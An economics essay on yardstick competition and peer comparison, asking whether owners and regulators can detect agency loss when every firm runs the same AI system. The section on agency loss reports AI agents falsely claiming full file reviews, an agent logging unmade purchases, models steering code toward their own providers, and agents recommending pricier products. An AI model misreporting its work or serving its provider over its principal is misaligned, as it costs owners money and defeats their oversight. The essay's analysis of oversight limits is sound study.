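# Yardstick competition when every firm runs the same AI systems

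## Judging firms by comparison with their peers

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation in which the price a firm may charge depends on the costs of similar firms rather than its own. It is one kind of relative performance evaluation, which means judging or rewarding someone by comparing their results with those of their peers. Company boards do this too. Suppose a company's profit is 5% lower than last year. Bad management could explain the fall, but so could higher energy prices or poorer customers, in which case good managers would have lost the 5% too. The board cannot tell which from the company's own accounts, but it usually can by looking at rivals' results. If their profits also fell by about 5%, it was probably a bad year for the whole trade. If they rose by 2%, the board can ask its managers to explain the gap of seven percentage points.

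In economics, the board is a principal, the party that someone else works for and that judges the work. Owners, regulators and customers can also be principals. The managers are the agent, the party that acts for the principal. A regulated firm or an AI system can also be an agent. Higher energy prices are a common shock, an event outside the agents' control that moves all firms' results together. The rivals are comparators, firms whose results serve as the standard for judging another firm. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture on incentives (2016), explains why comparators help. Their results contain information about the outside factors that affect the agent's own result. By allowing for those factors, the principal gets better evidence of what the agent did.

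The board wants to detect agency loss, which is how much worse off it is because its agent does not fully serve its aims. The accounts don't show this loss because they don't record what the company could have earned. A company could forgo a tenth of its possible profit every year and still report steady growth. The board can use what similar firms earned in the same year to estimate what was possible.

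A good deal of money already depends on comparing firms with their peers. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) found that 58% of performance-share awards to S&P 500 chief executives used shareholder return relative to a comparison group. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays hospitals a fixed sum per discharged patient. That sum is based on average national resource use for similar patients, not the cost of treating the individual, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, a guide by CMS, the agency that runs the programme. In England and Wales, the regulator Ofwat limits the revenue of 16 regional water companies and expects the less efficient to catch up with the more efficient. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) kept that expectation when it reset five of the limits, according to its *PR24 Final determinations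 summary* (2026).

The hospital payments come close to the original proposal for yardstick competition. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) observed that a regulated monopoly usually has little incentive to cut its costs, and proposed setting its price from the costs of identical firms. He described Medicare's scheme as very similar. Regulators also like the method because companies know their own costs better than any regulator does, and comparison reduces that advantage (Regulation Body of Knowledge, *Yardstick Regulation*).

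### Agency loss when the agent is an AI system

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave agency theory its standard form, dividing the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the residual loss that remains after both. Agency loss corresponds to this residual, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the term in the same way for AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the loss persists even when the agent has no salary to negotiate and no career to protect. Nobody can specify an objective completely, and an AI agent takes in material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, doesn't work on such an agent. Comparison with peers therefore can't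 motivate the agent, but the principal can still use it to decide whether to keep using the agent.

The loss could take several forms in a firm, and the easiest to document is a report that overstates the agent's work. A user who delegates a long task often has only the agent's final message to judge it by, which is the starting point of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025). In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, with files short enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single line was enough to count as touching it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed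 a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, so their reports hid real failures in the work.

Firms neglected quality that nobody measured long before they used AI. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' sales daily, and how some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank earned about $2.6 million from the accounts, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation, which the daily figures did not measure. The cause would be different with an AI system, which has no bonus to chase, but a system instructed to raise sales, with no instructions about reputation, could well neglect reputation too.

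An AI system may also spend the firm's money on its provider's services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on writing software that needed an outside service, such as data storage or messaging, in 20 scenarios where several providers offered comparable services. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of those providers. Six of the ten chose the affiliated provider significantly more often than unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents building whole repositories, the largest difference was 39.2 points. An early choice could also carry over into later files that had no technical need for it. The study counted choices in code and did not measure the resulting spending.

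Finally, the system may in effect pursue an aim its owner does not share. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) calls it "adversarial delegation" when a personal AI agent recommends more expensive products to users whose data suggest wealth, even though they never asked for that. A purchasing agent that treated a profitable firm this way would cost the firm money on every order.

None of this requires intent. *Et Tu, Brute?* treats the agent as a function from context and prices to recommendations, without assuming that it wants anything, and Smyth and colleagues compare what an agent reported with the record of what it did, without considering motive. Economics had already dropped the requirement of intent. As *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out, an agent with the same incentives as the principal can still act against the principal's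 wishes if the two have different information.

### AI as a tool and AI as the decision-maker

How much these failings matter when comparing firms depends on who makes the firms' decisions. A firm uses AI as a tool when, say, a manager asks for a sales forecast, compares it with what she knows about her customers, and then chooses a price. The AI is the decision-maker when it sets prices, makes purchases, hires people and reports to the board without a person deciding. Some cases fall in between, and job titles are a poor guide to them, since a manager who approves every recommendation unread has left the decision to the AI.

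Whether the AI advises managers or decides for them matters because managers differ. Ten managers with the same forecast will overrule it on different occasions and for different reasons, so their firms' results will diverge, and a board can learn something from the differences. When the AI decides, the firms lose both this source of variety and the managers' checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that giving an agent wider powers to act saves the principal the work of review but raises the residual loss.

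Businesses of this kind exist, but they are few and small. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real settings, has put agents in charge of shops and cafés, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson claims that they operate without a human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the agent Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the company's boutique, including whom to hire, but the founders helped with the lease and permits, and they do not expect the shop to make much money. By August Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Lichtenberg also describes a trial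 with Fortune's journalists in which another of the company's agents recorded items as bought when they were not. The false records made the agent's performance look better than it was, though the agent appears only to have been overloaded.

Most other evidence on AI management comes from simulations. *Business Arena* (2026) has an agent run a simulated online wholesale shop, from sourcing to finance, on the grounds that a live business would be an unsuitable first test. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which AI agents run all six firms, and describes business management as something such agents "may eventually take on".

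### What comparison cannot show

Comparison cannot show a failing that every comparator has.

For example, suppose an AI system makes the decisions at the company whose profits fell by 5%. Higher energy prices account for three of the five percentage points, and the other two come from the AI system's choice of expensive suppliers. If the company's rivals use the same system and lose the same two points, their profits also fall by 5%. The board sees no gap and wrongly attributes the whole fall to a bad year. A single rival that chose its suppliers in some other way would have lost only 3%, and the difference would have revealed the problem. Such a rival is an independent comparator, a firm whose decisions do not come from the AI system used by the firm being judged.

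The two points are a shared loss, the part of agency loss that is the same in every firm using the system. Anything beyond that is the firm's own loss, which the board can still detect by comparing the firm with its rivals. If the expensive suppliers cost this company three points and its rivals two, the board would see a gap of one point and reasonably try to close it, although that point is the smaller part of the loss.

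Catal and colleagues used the same subtraction, taking how often a model chose its own provider and deducting how often unaffiliated models chose that provider. In one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote it for Amazon's. Google's models score zero on that task because the unaffiliated models chose Google too. That score correctly answers the researchers' question about the effect of affiliation, but it wouldn't help an owner judge whether Google's service was the best buy.

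Smyth and colleagues found that, among incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user ranged from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. A principal who could only rank the models against each other would pick the one at 59% and might be satisfied with it. The researchers could tell that even the best model did badly because they had a record of which files each agent had touched, an outside measure that does not depend on peers' results.

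### The links in the argument

For a whole industry to suffer a loss that its judges do not notice, four things have to be true together.

1. Models fail alike. The systems in different firms must go wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Even a common model does not guarantee this, since each firm gives it different instructions and data. All twelve models in the study by Smyth and colleagues often misreported their work, which suggests a common tendency across providers, though not in identical form: Grok-4.6 mostly left the gap unmentioned, while Claude Opus 5, when it misled, always claimed a full review. Nor does the study establish that the models skip the same files. For a year's profit, similar rates of failure may be enough to hide the loss; for a single expensive accident to look like bad luck, the firms must fail on the same occasion.

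2. Firms let the models decide. A count of firms that use AI does not establish this, because it includes all those that use it as a tool. A boutique in San Francisco does, for one boutique.

3. The failing costs the principal something. An odd preference in a test becomes agency loss only when somebody ends up with less than they could have had. Missed defects come near to that. A preference for one cloud service over an equally good and equally cheap one does not.

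4. No outside measure catches it. An audit against known outcomes would reveal a shared loss however many firms had it. Some principals have a crude safeguard already, such as the third of companies in Colucci's sample that limit payouts when their own shareholders have lost money, but a failing that merely slows growth would pass it. Elsewhere the measure is missing: the CMA found a lack of robust evidence about the condition of water companies' pipes and other assets.

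If any one of these is false, the conclusion fails. Firms can still be usefully compared if their models err in different ways, or if their managers overrule the same model differently. Even good evidence for one link doesn't establish the others.

The complete chain is a prediction from theory that nobody has yet measured in an industry that AI systems run. No such industry exists, and even if one did, a researcher who compared its firms only with one another would miss the shared loss for the same reason the board does. The study would need firms that decide by other means, or an outside measure of what the firms could have achieved.

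## Theory: how comparison with peers controls an agent

A board can look at rivals' profits to judge how much luck affected its managers' results. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, economists worked out when such evidence is worth using and how a principal can base pay or regulated prices on it.

### When a peer's result is worth using

The theory begins with a single agent that chooses how hard to work. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends on luck as well as effort. Under a fixed wage, the agent has no reason to work. If pay rises with the outcome, the agent has a reason to work but also bears the risk of bad luck, and an agent that dislikes risk will want compensation for it.

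Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that adding a further piece of information to a contract is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the outcome does not already reveal. Economists call this the informativeness principle. "Valuable" here means that a contract using the information can leave both principal and agent strictly better off than a contract based on the outcome alone.

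In symbols, let x be the outcome, y the extra signal and a the agent's effort. The signal is worthless when

f(x, y | a) = f(x | a) × f(y | x),

because effort then affects only the outcome. Once the principal knows x, the signal has the same distribution whether the agent worked or not. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions change the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes. The break-in is then evidence of carelessness and the size of the loss is not, so the best policy charges a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest in full.

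Holmström proved in the 1979 paper that any informative signal has some value, even if it is very noisy and can make pay more erratic, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. The proof doesn't establish how large that value is, and for a poor signal it could be very small.

A supervisor's report is direct evidence of an agent's effort, whereas a rival's profit is only indirect evidence, because it reflects the luck that both firms had. The 1979 paper gives a simpler example of indirect evidence, in which a repairman's machine can break down because of a part he maintains or a part he doesn't. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was the part he doesn't maintain.

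Holmström argues in his Nobel lecture that a firm's profit depends on things its managers don't control. Anything that moves with those outside factors can help to filter them out, so rivals' results can be useful in setting a manager's pay. He was replying to the accounting rule that an agent's pay should depend only on things the agent controls, which seems to forbid using rivals' results because no manager controls a rival's profit.

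Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, extended the analysis to several agents and concluded that "Competition per se is worthless". It is useful only for the information it provides. Suppose two sales managers work in markets with nothing in common. If one manager's bonus depends on the other's sales, the principal makes her pay more random without learning anything about her work.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, prove this by replacing the lottery, at each level of the manager's own sales, with the fixed sum that she would value equally. Her incentives don't change, but because she dislikes risk, the fixed sum is smaller than the lottery's average payout, and the principal keeps the difference.

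### A model with two agents

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) presents a simple model in which two agents each run a project that either succeeds or fails. The principal sees the results but not the effort. For illustration, suppose that an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it shirks, and that working costs it 1. The agents are risk-neutral but have no savings, so the principal can withhold pay but cannot fine them.

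A parameter g measures how much the two agents share their luck. If g is zero, two working agents both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Shared luck adds g to each of these probabilities. It lowers the probability that only the first agent succeeds from 0.16 to 0.16 − g, and does the same to the probability that only the second succeeds. Each agent's chance of success stays at 0.8.

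Take pay on own results first. The principal offers a bonus b for success. An agent that works expects 0.8b − 1, and one that shirks expects 0.4b. It therefore works if

0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 2.5.

With the smallest bonus that makes the agent work, the agent expects to receive 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Working costs it 1, so it keeps a surplus of 1. The principal therefore pays 2 on average for work that the agent would have done for 1 if the principal could see whether it worked. Shared luck doesn't affect this result, since g does not appear in the calculation.

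Now let the principal pay a bonus B only when the agent succeeds and its peer fails. Assume that the peer works. An agent that works wins the bonus with probability 0.8 × 0.2 − g = 0.16 − g. One that shirks wins it with probability 0.4 × 0.2 − g = 0.08 − g. It works if

(0.16 − g)B − 1 ≥ (0.08 − g)B.

The terms in g cancel, leaving 0.08B ≥ 1, so the cheapest sufficient bonus is 12.5. The expected payment is (0.16 − g) × 12.5 = 2 − 12.5g. After the cost of working, the agent's surplus is

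1 − 12.5g = (0.08 − g) / 0.08.

At g = 0.04 this comes to 0.5, half of what the agent keeps under pay on own results.

| g | Chance of the bonus if the agent works | Chance if it shirks | Expected pay | Agent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two middle columns show where the saving comes from. With no shared luck, working doubles the agent's chance of the bonus, just as it doubles the chance of plain success, so the principal gains nothing from comparison. At g = 0.04, working triples the chance of the bonus. At g = 0.08, a shirking agent never succeeds when a working peer fails, so winning the bonus proves that the agent worked. None of this takes much shared luck. The correlation between two working agents' results is g / 0.16, which is 0.25 at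 g = 0.04, where the surplus has halved.

The best pay scheme also depends on the sign of g. If one agent's good luck tends to be the other's bad luck, g is negative, and Fleckinger and colleagues show that the principal should then reward the two for succeeding together. This would be a mistake when the agents share luck. At g = 0.04, a bonus for joint success would leave each agent a surplus of 1.125, which is more than they would get if each were paid on their own results.

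Comparison also has no use if a simpler contract already works perfectly. If the agents did have savings, the principal could pay 1.5 for success and charge 1 for failure. The agent would then earn 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, just enough to cover its effort. The gap between success and failure would still be 2.5, so the agent would work, and there would be no surplus for comparison to reduce.

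A bonus of 12.5 that a hard-working agent wins 12% of the time is a harsh way to pay anyone who dislikes risk. For such agents, Fleckinger and colleagues find a more graduated scheme when luck is shared. Pay is highest for succeeding alone, followed by succeeding together, failing together and failing alone. Paying more for failing together than for failing alone is the right policy if shared luck caused both failures.

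### Using the comparison to judge an agent

A bonus won't motivate an AI system, but its owner can use the same probabilities to decide whether to keep it. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that the system serves the firm well and succeeds with probability 0.8, or serves it badly and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the system then fails, the owner should raise the probability that it is bad from 50% to 75%, because a bad system fails three times as often as a good one (0.6 against 0.2).

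Next the owner looks at a peer that is known to serve its own firm well, with g at 0.04. The probability that the owner's system fails and the peer succeeds is 0.44 if the owner's system is bad and 0.12 if it is good. If this happens, the owner should raise the estimated probability that the system is bad from 75% to 79%. If both fail, the corresponding probabilities are 0.16 and 0.08, and the estimate drops to 67%. With g at zero, the estimate stays at 75% whatever the peer did, as the informativeness principle requires.

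Holmström remarks in the lecture that in the contract models the principal already knows the agent is working, because the contract gives the agent reason to, and the pay scheme only looks as if the principal were drawing inferences from the results. An owner whose agent doesn't respond to pay really does draw inferences from the comparison with a peer. Those inferences depend heavily on the peer serving its own firm well, because otherwise the fact that both agents failed doesn't excuse the owner's agent.

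### Shleifer's yardstick

If a regulator reimburses a monopoly's costs, the monopoly earns the same whether it cuts them or not. Shleifer's scheme removes this link between a firm's own costs and what it receives. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives the scheme in full. There are n separate markets, each with one monopoly. All the firms face the same demand, Q(p) units at price p, and must spend the same amount, F(c), to bring unit cost down to c. The regulator knows neither function. It only needs to observe each firm's actual unit cost and what the firm spent on reducing it.

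It then sets two amounts for each firm i. The price pᵢ equals the average unit cost of all the other firms, and a transfer Tᵢ equals their average spending on cost reduction. The firm's profit is

(pᵢ − cᵢ) Q(pᵢ) + Tᵢ − F(cᵢ).

Nothing the firm does can change pᵢ or Tᵢ, which depend only on the others. All it can do is choose cᵢ so as to make its own total cost, cᵢQ(pᵢ) + F(cᵢ), as small as possible. At the minimum,

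Q(pᵢ) + F′(cᵢ) = 0,

which means the firm goes on spending until the last pound spent saves exactly one pound in production. Since the firms are identical, they all arrive at the same unit cost. Each price then equals each firm's own cost, each transfer covers its own spending, and profit is zero. A regulator that knew everything about the industry would have chosen the same cost and the same price.

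A numerical example makes the incentive easier to see. Let customers in each market buy 10 units at any price. Unit cost starts at 20, and reducing it to c costs (20 − c)² / 2. Each firm minimises

10c + (20 − c)² / 2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10 − (20 − c) = 0, so c = 10, and the firm spends 10² / 2 = 50 to reach that cost. The price is 10 and the transfer is 50. If customers fund the transfer, they pay 10 × 10 + 50 = 150, compared with 10 × 20 = 200 without any cost reduction.

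Suppose one firm leaves its unit cost at 20 while the others cut theirs to 10. It receives 150, spends 200 and loses 50. If it is the only firm to cut, it receives 200, spends 150 and makes a profit of 50. With demand fixed, a unit cost of 10 is the firm's best choice whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to predict their choices.

The price formula also adjusts for common shocks without any work by the regulator. If higher energy prices add 3 to every firm's unit cost, every firm's price rises by 3, and no firm is penalized for a cost it couldn't prevent. The formula passes on any cost that all the firms bear, whatever caused it.

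### Ranking many contestants

A principal that can tell which of its agents did best, but can't reliably measure how well any of them did, can still run a tournament, in which rewards depend only on rank. Promotion works this way, and so does an investor's practice of selling the worst performer in a sector each year.

Green and Stokey (1982), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compared tournaments with individual contracts when a common shock adds the same amount to every agent's output and so does not affect their ranking. They proved that individual contracts do better when there is no common shock, because ranking then only exposes an agent to other agents' luck. Tournaments do better when the range of the shock is wide enough. With enough agents, a principal who sees only outputs and runs the best tournament does as well as one who can observe the shock.

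Comparison works better with more peers because each agent's own luck tends to cancel out in a large group. Nalebuff and Stiglitz give the example of an exam taken by many students, where the average mark is a good measure of how hard the exam was. If a firm's own luck typically moves its profit by 10 points, the average of four firms is typically off by 5 points, and the average of a hundred by 1. Only luck that the firms don't share cancels out in this way.

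Nalebuff and Stiglitz also value tournaments because pay adjusts automatically. When a new machine makes a job easier for everyone, an employer who pays by the piece has to renegotiate the rate, which is slow and contentious. In a tournament, everyone produces more but competes for the same prizes, so pay per unit falls without negotiation.

The paper finds that with many contestants, a well-designed contest can often come close to the result the principal would get if it could see everything. A penalty for coming last achieves this better than a prize for coming first. If a hundred equally good contestants compete for a prize, each has a 1% chance of winning, so one who gives up loses very little and saves all the effort. Under a penalty, each has a 1% chance of coming last while everyone works, but one who gives up is almost certain to come last. The paper also shows that a contest is usually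 better if the winner has to win by a clear margin, because a narrow win may only be luck.

Ranking discards information, and in the two-agent model this leaves the principal worse off than paying each agent on its own results. Suppose the better performer wins a prize W and a coin toss decides ties. Against a peer that works, an agent wins 50% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it shirks, for any value of g. It works if 0.5W − 1 ≥ 0.3W, so the prize must be at least 5. With a prize of 5, the agent keeps a surplus of 1.5, compared with 1 under pay on own results.

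The tournament's advantage is that the principal needs almost no information to run it. Fleckinger and colleagues consider a principal who sometimes mistakes a joint failure for a joint success. Paying each agent for its own results then becomes expensive, because the principal pays bonuses for failures, while the tournament costs the same as before. With the numbers used here and g at 0.04, the tournament becomes cheaper once the principal makes this mistake in more than 71% of joint failures. So a principal has good reason to rely on rank alone when it has hardly any other measure of success, but that is also when it is least able to notice that all the contestants have done badly.

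### What the schemes assume

The firms have to be similar, or differ in ways that the regulator can measure. Suppose one company in Shleifer's scheme serves hilly country and starts with a unit cost of 24, but has the same opportunities for saving as the others. It cuts its unit cost by 10, to 14, and spends 140 + 50 = 190. The regulator allows it only 150, based on the other firms' costs, so it loses 40 despite being well run. The other companies gain a total of 40, because the hilly company's high cost raises the averages that set their prices. A regulator who knows how much hills add to costs can correct for them, and Shleifer showed how to extend the scheme to such differences. Armstrong and Sappington warn that a regulator who corrects badly will cause hardship for some firms and give unearned profit to others.

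The basic scheme also leaves out uncertainty. If costs depend partly on luck and the firms' owners dislike risk, tying a firm's revenue entirely to other firms' costs exposes its owners to too much risk. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that the regulator should generally still give some weight to comparison, but less than Shleifer's formula does.

Yardstick competition can also penalise innovation. If a company develops a cheaper way of treating water and its neighbours copy it, their costs fall, and so does the price that the company is allowed to charge. A regulator that cannot promise to limit its use of comparison may even do more harm than one that is forbidden to compare companies.

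Holmström cautions that comparing managers can stop those who work together from helping one another. It can also distort their decisions. For example, removing the whole effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would generally be unwise, because the executive has to take those prices into account when deciding where to invest.

The agents must also not collude, though in the two-agent model they would gain by doing so. At g = 0.04, with the bonus of 12.5 for succeeding where the peer fails, each working agent keeps a surplus of 0.5. If both shirk, each wins the bonus with probability 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.2 and so expects 2.5, five times as much, with no cost of effort. The only obstacle is that each can gain by working while the other shirks. The one who works then wins with probability 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.44, which is worth 4.5 after the cost of effort. If the other works, an agent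 does equally well either way, since 12.5 is the smallest bonus that makes working worthwhile. With a slightly larger bonus, each agent does better by working whatever the other does, but both would still prefer that neither worked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When agents are paid on their own results, they gain nothing by colluding, since two shirking agents would each expect 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, exactly what they keep by working.

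The temptation to collude is weaker in the example of Shleifer's scheme. If every firm left its cost at 20, every price would be 20 and every profit would be zero, just as when they all cut to 10. Owners would neither gain nor lose from such an agreement, but managers who want to avoid the work of cutting costs would gain. Customers would pay 200 instead of 150. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that repeatedly face such a regulator, and found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth.

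The incentive to cut costs depends on each firm choosing on its own, so preventing agreements isn't enough. In Armstrong and Sappington's model, the firms choose their spending simultaneously and independently, each taking the others' expected choices as given. A firm cuts its costs because it could gain by doing better than the others or lose by doing worse. Firms that take their decisions from the same AI system may never face that possible gain or loss, even without an agreement.

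## Theory: what is lost when the peers share one AI system

Models of comparison between firms assume that the firms share luck but choose their conduct separately. If one AI system makes decisions for all of them, they share part of their conduct too. Economists wrote these models about human managers, so applying them to AI is an inference. If it holds, a principal who compares the firms will miss a loss they all share, the reward for cutting costs can disappear, and competition for customers may stop forcing firms to cut waste. The principal misses the loss whenever the firms fail in the same way, but the reward for cutting costs disappears only if their choices also move together, which shared software alone does not guarantee.

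### A shared loss looks like a bad year

A firm's result for the year can be written as

result = attainable result − shared loss − own loss + common shock + noise.

The attainable result is what the firm would earn in an ordinary year if its agent fully served the owner. The common shock is negative in a bad year and positive in a good one. Noise is luck that affects only this firm.

Suppose the board subtracts the average result of peers that run the same AI system and have the same opportunities. The attainable result cancels, and so do the common shock and the shared loss. What remains is

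gap = (peers' average own loss − firm's own loss) + (firm's noise − peers' average noise).

Like the shock, the shared loss drops out because it is equal in every firm. Adding more peers of the same kind doesn't help. A shared loss of 12 in an ordinary year gives each firm the same figures as a shock of −12 with no shared loss.

A long record helps only a little. Averaging results over a decade may cancel out good and bad years, but not a constant loss. To recognise the average as low, though, the board would have to know what result was attainable, and it was using the peers to estimate that.

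Comparing the firm with others that don't use AI can also fail to reveal the loss. Suppose that firms with the AI system could earn 100, but the system loses their owners 12, so they earn 88. Firms without it earn 80, which is the most they can. Each AI-run firm then matches its AI-run peers and beats the rest by 8. Both comparisons look good, although the owners of each AI-run firm get 12 less than the system could have earned.

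The lead of 8 is the AI's contribution of 20 minus the loss of 12. An owner can correctly conclude from the lead that they should not go back to human managers, but they cannot detect the loss from it until the loss exceeds the contribution.

| Attainable with AI | Shared loss | Result | Lead over firms earning 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 88 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | −5 |
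| 120 | 30 | 90 | 10 |

In the last row, a more capable system loses its owners 30, but its lead is larger than in the first row. A board that tracked the lead from year to year would conclude that the system was serving it better.

A comparator exposes the whole loss only if it can earn 100 and does. A rival with an equally capable system from another provider, and a shared loss of only 5, would earn 95 and expose 7 of the 12. Leaving noise aside, the gap between a firm and the best comparable firm is therefore a minimum for its agency loss, and the true figure could be much higher.

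### Shared luck and shared conduct

In the two-agent model, comparison was more useful when the agents' results were correlated, because the correlation came from luck. Correlation that comes from the agents' conduct makes comparison less useful, and a principal who sees only results cannot tell which source produced the correlation.

Take the two hard-working agents with g, the measure of shared luck, at 0.04. Both succeed with probability 0.68, both fail with probability 0.08, and each succeeds alone with probability 0.12. Now replace them with two agents that have no luck in common but run the same AI system. In half of all periods the system copes well with conditions, and each agent is certain to succeed. In the other half it copes badly, and each succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the other. The chance that both succeed is

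(1 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.68,

and the chance that both fail is (0 + 0.4 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.08. Each succeeds alone with probability (0 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.12. These are the same four figures as before, so counting the results of a thousand periods would not help the principal to choose between the two explanations. Yet the hard-working agents are doing all they can, while the AI system costs its principal a fifth of the successes it would have if the system always coped as well as it does half the time.

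The difference also changes what an owner should conclude from a peer's failure. In the earlier example, when a peer known to serve its own firm well failed, the probability that the owner's system was bad fell from 75% to 67%.

Suppose instead that the peer runs the same system, so both firms have a good system or both have a bad one. With g still at 0.04, the probability that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.40 if the system is bad and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it is good. The estimate should now rise to 83%.

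| What the owner knows about the peer | Probability of a bad system if the peer also fails | If the peer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| It serves its own firm well | 67% | 79% |
| It runs the same system | 83% | 63% |

In the first row the peer's failure is an excuse, but in the second it is further evidence against the system, because the peer is effectively another trial of the same product. An owner who doesn't know what software a rival uses can therefore adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

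A second trial is informative here only because the owner knows that good systems succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 40%. A board that relies on the peers to learn what good performance looks like doesn't have these figures.

### The effective number of comparators

The benefit of comparing a firm with more peers depends on the error correlation, r, which is 0 if the peers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A peer's error is its departure from what was possible that year. It excludes the common shock, which also affects the judged firm.

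Let each of n peers have errors with variance v, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent firms would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of comparators, the number of independent firms that would carry as much information as the correlated firms at hand.

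| Error correlation r | 10 firms | 100 firms | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a modest correlation between firms' errors makes the average of a large group much less accurate. If each firm's error is typically 10 points, the average of a hundred firms is typically off by 1 point when the errors are independent, but by 4.6 points when r = 0.2, which is hardly better than the average of four independent firms. Experiments on how often AI models make the same mistakes give some indication of what r might be.

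When the correlation between firms' errors differs from pair to pair, r is the average over all pairs. Suppose ten firms use two AI systems, five firms on each, and errors are identical within a system and unrelated between systems. The average correlation is 4/9, and the effective number is 2. If eight firms use one system and two use the other, the effective number falls to 1.5.

The formula covers errors that average out to zero over time. A constant shared loss is worse, because adding firms does not reduce it.

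Meanwhile the comparison appears to become more precise. If the judged firm's errors have the same correlation with its peers' errors, the variance of the gap between the firm and the peer average is

v × (1 − r) × (1 + 1/n).

With ten peers and typical errors of 10 points, the gap is typically 10.5 points at r = 0 and 4.7 points at r = 0.8. The closer bunching at r = 0.8 makes the firm's own loss easier to detect, since a firm 10 points behind the others is much more conspicuous. But it also means that the group provides little evidence of what was possible. A board could easily miss this, because closely bunched results look like a sign that it has chosen its comparators well.

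### The reward for cutting costs

Yardstick competition is supposed to give firms a reason to economise as well as to inform the regulator. Suppose one decision-maker sets the same unit cost c for all the firms in Shleifer's scheme. Each firm's price is then c and its transfer is F(c), its own spending on cost reduction, so its profit is

(c − c) × Q(c) + F(c) − F(c) = 0.

This holds whatever c is, so customers in the earlier example could pay 200 instead of 150 without any effect on profit. Because profit doesn't depend on c, any other consideration can determine c, such as the preference for a provider's own services that Catal and colleagues found in some models.

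*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) models two firms whose managers value a quiet life. Each firm sells 34 − p/2 units at price p, and its manager gets a benefit of 40c − c² from a unit cost of c. The benefit rises until c reaches 20, because high costs spare the manager the effort of reducing them. If the managers choose separately, both settle on a cost of 4, which is also best for society, and each gets a payoff of 144. If they choose jointly, they set the cost at 20 and each gets 400. The regulated price rises with the cost from 4 to 20, so the customers in each market lose 448, counting the higher price and the purchases they give up, while the manager gains 256.

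Changing the yardstick doesn't solve the problem. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, compared four yardsticks for setting prices: the other firms' average cost, two kinds of industry-wide average, and the lowest cost in the industry. If all firms have the same cost, the price equals that cost under all four. A single decision-maker choosing for every firm would therefore pick the same cost under each yardstick, the one that suits managers best.

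The temptation to cut costs alone prevents joint slackness among separate managers. In the example by Potters and colleagues, a manager who cuts costs to 8 while the other stays at 20 gets 544, more than the 400 each gets from joint slackness. The other manager's firm must then sell at 8 what costs it 20 to produce, and if it has to keep serving its customers, that manager's payoff falls to 40. A decision-maker in charge of both firms would compare this total of 584 with the 800 from joint slackness and leave both firms' costs at 20.

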